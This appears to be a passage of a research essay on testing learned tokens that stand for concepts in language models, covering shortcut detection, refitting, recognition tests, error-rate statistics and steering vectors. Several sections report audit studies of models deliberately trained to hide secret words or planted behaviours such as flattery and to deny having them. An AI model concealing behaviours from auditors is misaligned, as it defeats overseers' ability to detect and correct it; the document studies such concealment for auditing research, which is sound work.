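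After the later training, the models included history less often when the token was absent. On Gemma, 52% to 60% of answers included it, compared with 89% on sports advice with the standard pairs. A likely reason is that one part of the token's training used only the reckless answer as the target for requests for "a ⟨new token⟩ answer", so a token that also conveyed history would have fitted better. Balancing the pairs removes a shortcut only if the loss always compares both answers.

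### Refitting and shortcuts nobody listed

Refitting the token with different starting words and random seeds shows how much of its meaning came from the starting point or from chance. Africa and Holmes needed this check when four tokens trained the same way gave quite different results in later use.

Refitting can also point to shortcuts that nobody listed. In the two-number example, the tokens that started at (0, 0) and at "rude" responded differently to a brief, polite answer. Someone who had never thought of bluntness could discover it by reading the answers where the tokens' responses differ.

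Agreement between refits is much weaker evidence, because they may share a shortcut. Any starting word with equal amounts of brevity and bluntness leads to (1, 1), so ten neutral starting words would give ten identical tokens, all of them half wrong.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a way to search for disagreement in image and text classifiers. They illustrate it with training pictures in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could learn either the animal or the background and label every picture correctly. Their method trains one network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads must label the training pictures correctly, but a penalty discourages any relationship between their answers on a second set of pictures, which needs no labels:

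L_MI = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂) ).

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' answers, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same feature.

Suppose the second set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on exactly half the pictures, so the penalty is zero. People label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that classifies them correctly.

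Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every training waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The method's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 82.4%. Choosing the better of two separately trained networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background, so refitting alone can miss a shortcut. The method also did better with four labelled pictures than two other ways of using the labels did with 128.

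The method needs a second set in which the features don't always occur together. If it contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, like the training pictures, two correct heads would always agree, and the penalty could only make one of them wrong. The method also did not always do best. In classifying hair colour in portraits, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group, while a rival method reached 81.1%. But the rival needed group labels to choose its settings, and without them it fell to 40.6%.

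The same idea could work for learned tokens. Researchers could fit two tokens to the same brief, blunt answers, with a penalty when the model judges new answers the same way under both tokens. This might push one token towards (2, 0) and the other towards (0, 2), and one correctly labelled brief, polite answer would then be enough to choose between them. The method would work best with yes-or-no questions about whether an answer fits the token, because if the model wrote answers instead, trivial differences in wording could satisfy the penalty.

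### Recognition, negation and combination

A learned token can enable a model to produce a concept but not to recognise it, or the reverse, so each ability needs its own test. Separate tests are especially important if the model will use the token to score results, because scoring is a form of recognition.

Africa and Holmes measured recognition in two ways. The model had to rank an answer with the concept above one without it at least 80% of the time. It also had to choose the same answer in at least 60% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped, a test meant to detect a model that mostly picks whichever answer comes first.

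A token can pass such a test without having the intended meaning if the right and wrong answers differ in more than the concept. The harassment replies, for example, also differed in register. The remedy is again to use contrast cases, where the wrong answers differ from the right ones only in the concept.

Negating a token and combining it with other words can show that it works only in its training sentence or that it overrides the rest of the request. But a token that has stopped working also passes the negation test, so people should try it in a similarly worded positive request too.

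The surrounding sentence may also cause the effect by itself. Africa and Holmes tried the sentence "Produce ⟨new token⟩ in this response" as a label for reckless advice in later training. When the token had no meaning of its own, part of the model's behaviour became attached to the words around it. A control for this is to put an unrelated token in the same sentence and check whether the result changes.

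Tests that combine learned tokens also need a comparison with ordinary words. If a small model can't write a short answer in French when asked in ordinary words, its failure to do so with two learned tokens is weak evidence about what those tokens mean.

### Descriptions, and tokens with a planted meaning

Asking the model to describe its token can suggest shortcuts that nobody had listed. Plug-in evaluation then tests the description, and it detects descriptions that have no effect on the model. A bad description can still pass if the score measures only one thing. For example, an instruction to write random words scored higher for wrongness than the token did. A stricter version would run the model on the same contrast cases with the description and with the token, then compare the answers one by one.

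None of this shows how often a description method misses a shortcut. To measure that, researchers can plant shortcuts themselves. They might fit 40 tokens for brevity, 20 to answers that are all blunt and 20 to a set in which half the answers are polite. Because the planting might fail, they would use contrast cases to confirm which tokens had picked up bluntness. Someone who didn't know which tokens were which would then apply the description method to all 40.

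The trial measures both the share of shortcuts the method finds and the share of clean tokens it wrongly flags. Twenty tokens of each kind allow only a rough estimate. If the method found the shortcut in 16 of 20, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Researchers have run similar trials on whole models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They tested these "oracles" on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles named the word only 21% of the time, though that was up from 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

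An unreliable method would be more useful if people could tell when to trust it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words, and between 17% and 65% of their answers were correct. The oracles' stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a model with the secret word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer.

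Asking the same question twenty times and checking how often the answers agreed worked much better. In the "blue" example, 75% of the answers agreed in the case the oracle got right, and 10% in the case it got wrong. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune this measure, so a few planted meanings could help people interpret a method's answers as well as test the method.

Accuracy rose further when Torrielli and colleagues scored a list of 20 possible words instead of letting the oracle write freely. But this version, the most accurate, can only pick a word from the list, so it will miss any shortcut that isn't listed, as ordinary contrast cases do.

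In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for one country's interests. They taught each behaviour through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it, which made 56 models in all. An AI agent then questioned each model, using different tools in different trials, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

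The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination, which used documents, and 22.2% with the hardest, which used demonstrations. How a token was fitted might matter in the same way. A description method that works on tokens fitted to definitions may fail on tokens fitted to example answers, so planted trials should include both.

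These success rates are also generous, because one right guess in ten counted as a success, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise by accident. A method that fails on planted tokens is probably unfit for real ones, but success on planted tokens is weaker evidence that a method will work on real ones.

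### How much evidence an objective needs

Suppose a token scores answers, and count it as an error when an answer without the intended concept gets a high score. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true error rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. So 3,000 trials without an error put the error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. With one error, the same conclusion takes about 4,700 trials. Hewitt and colleagues' main tests used 100 questions, and a perfect result on that many would only put the error rate below 3%.

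Those trials have to be independent, and 300 questions in ten wordings each are not 3,000 independent trials. If the grader misses half of all errors, 3,000 apparently clean trials only put the error rate below 0.2%. The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test.

Now suppose a system searches 1,000 independent candidates for the one that the token scores highest. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one candidate is an error is

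1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 100 candidates the chance is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain.

How often the search selects an error depends on how highly errors score. The winner is an error 0.1% of the time if errors score no higher than good answers, and 63% of the time if they always score highest. A shortcut brings the rate closer to 63%. With a token at (1, 1), for example, a brief, blunt answer scores 2, but a long answer that is three times as blunt scores 3. Any search that can make answers blunter will therefore eventually select the long one.

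This is why the same token can be good enough for labeling answers but unfit as an objective. If it mislabels one answer in 1,000, the other 999 labels are still useful, but optimizing for the token can select the mislabeled answer. Keeping the chance of an error among 1,000 candidates below 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes roughly 300,000 trials without an error.

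Even those trials may not be enough, because a system in training doesn't draw its candidates independently. Once it finds an error that scores highly, training makes similar errors more common. Training may also lead the system to answers unlike any in the test, and the measured error rate doesn't apply to those.

A second token could help if its errors were independent of the first one's. If each had an error rate of 0.1%, both would be wrong about the same answer only once in a million, and the chance that 1,000 candidates included such an answer would be 0.1%. But two tokens fitted to the same examples are likely to share a shortcut, so the second would add little protection. It is probably more useful for people to compare the highest-scoring results, where errors should be most common, with the intended concept.

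### How much checking is enough

Someone who only wants shorter answers could reasonably call all this excessive. They read every answer, they use the token in one kind of request, and if it fails they only have to try again. For limited uses like this, it is enough to test how the model behaves when the token is added to typical requests. If a token's meaning is its effect on the model, behaviour is also the right thing to measure.

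*AuditBench* gives this view some support. Talking to the models without any special tool revealed the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which only gave the model many pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models but were less successful overall.

The opposing view is that behaviour on any finite set of inputs leaves too much open, so a token with serious consequences needs internal evidence as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. They studied steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations at one layer to make its answers more polite, for example. For a small vector v, the effect on the model's output is approximately

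α · J · v,

where α is the strength and J is a matrix of slopes that records how the output responds to each number in the activations. If some other vector v₀ has J · v₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Infinitely many vectors can therefore cause the same behaviour, and the behaviour can't show which of them represents politeness inside the model.

Across two models and five traits, vectors from two different methods often pointed in very different directions, but their measured effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that both had almost no effect would also show a small difference.

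Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that reliable interpretation needs more than behavioural tests. Someone who favours behavioural tests could reasonably reply that the difference between two vectors doesn't matter in practice if they have the same effect on every input. But J changes with the prompt, so vectors that act alike on the tested prompts may act differently on others. Internal evidence would be valuable if it could be used to predict which prompts those are. Judging by the planted trials, current methods seem more useful for choosing what to test than for replacing the tests.

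A third view is that people should use a plain-language definition wherever one exists. Anyone can read, dispute and correct a definition, unlike a vector of thousands of numbers. The loss in performance may be small, since long written descriptions steered Gemma almost as well as the learned tokens did, and the ordinary word "hallucinations" reduced false answers at least as much as the learned token.

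The case for learned tokens is strongest where ordinary words work poorly. Llama recast children's mistakes far more often with a learned token than with the word "recasting", although full definitions in the prompt worked even better. Some concepts, such as "likely", have no short definition that people could read and apply. Africa and Holmes chose a token partly because users can't type it and so can't use it to trigger an unwanted behaviour, as they could with an English phrase.

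Plain words need checking too, because a model's meaning for an ordinary word can differ from a reader's. Asking Gemma for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter. But people can at least use a written definition to judge the results themselves, even if the scoring uses a token.
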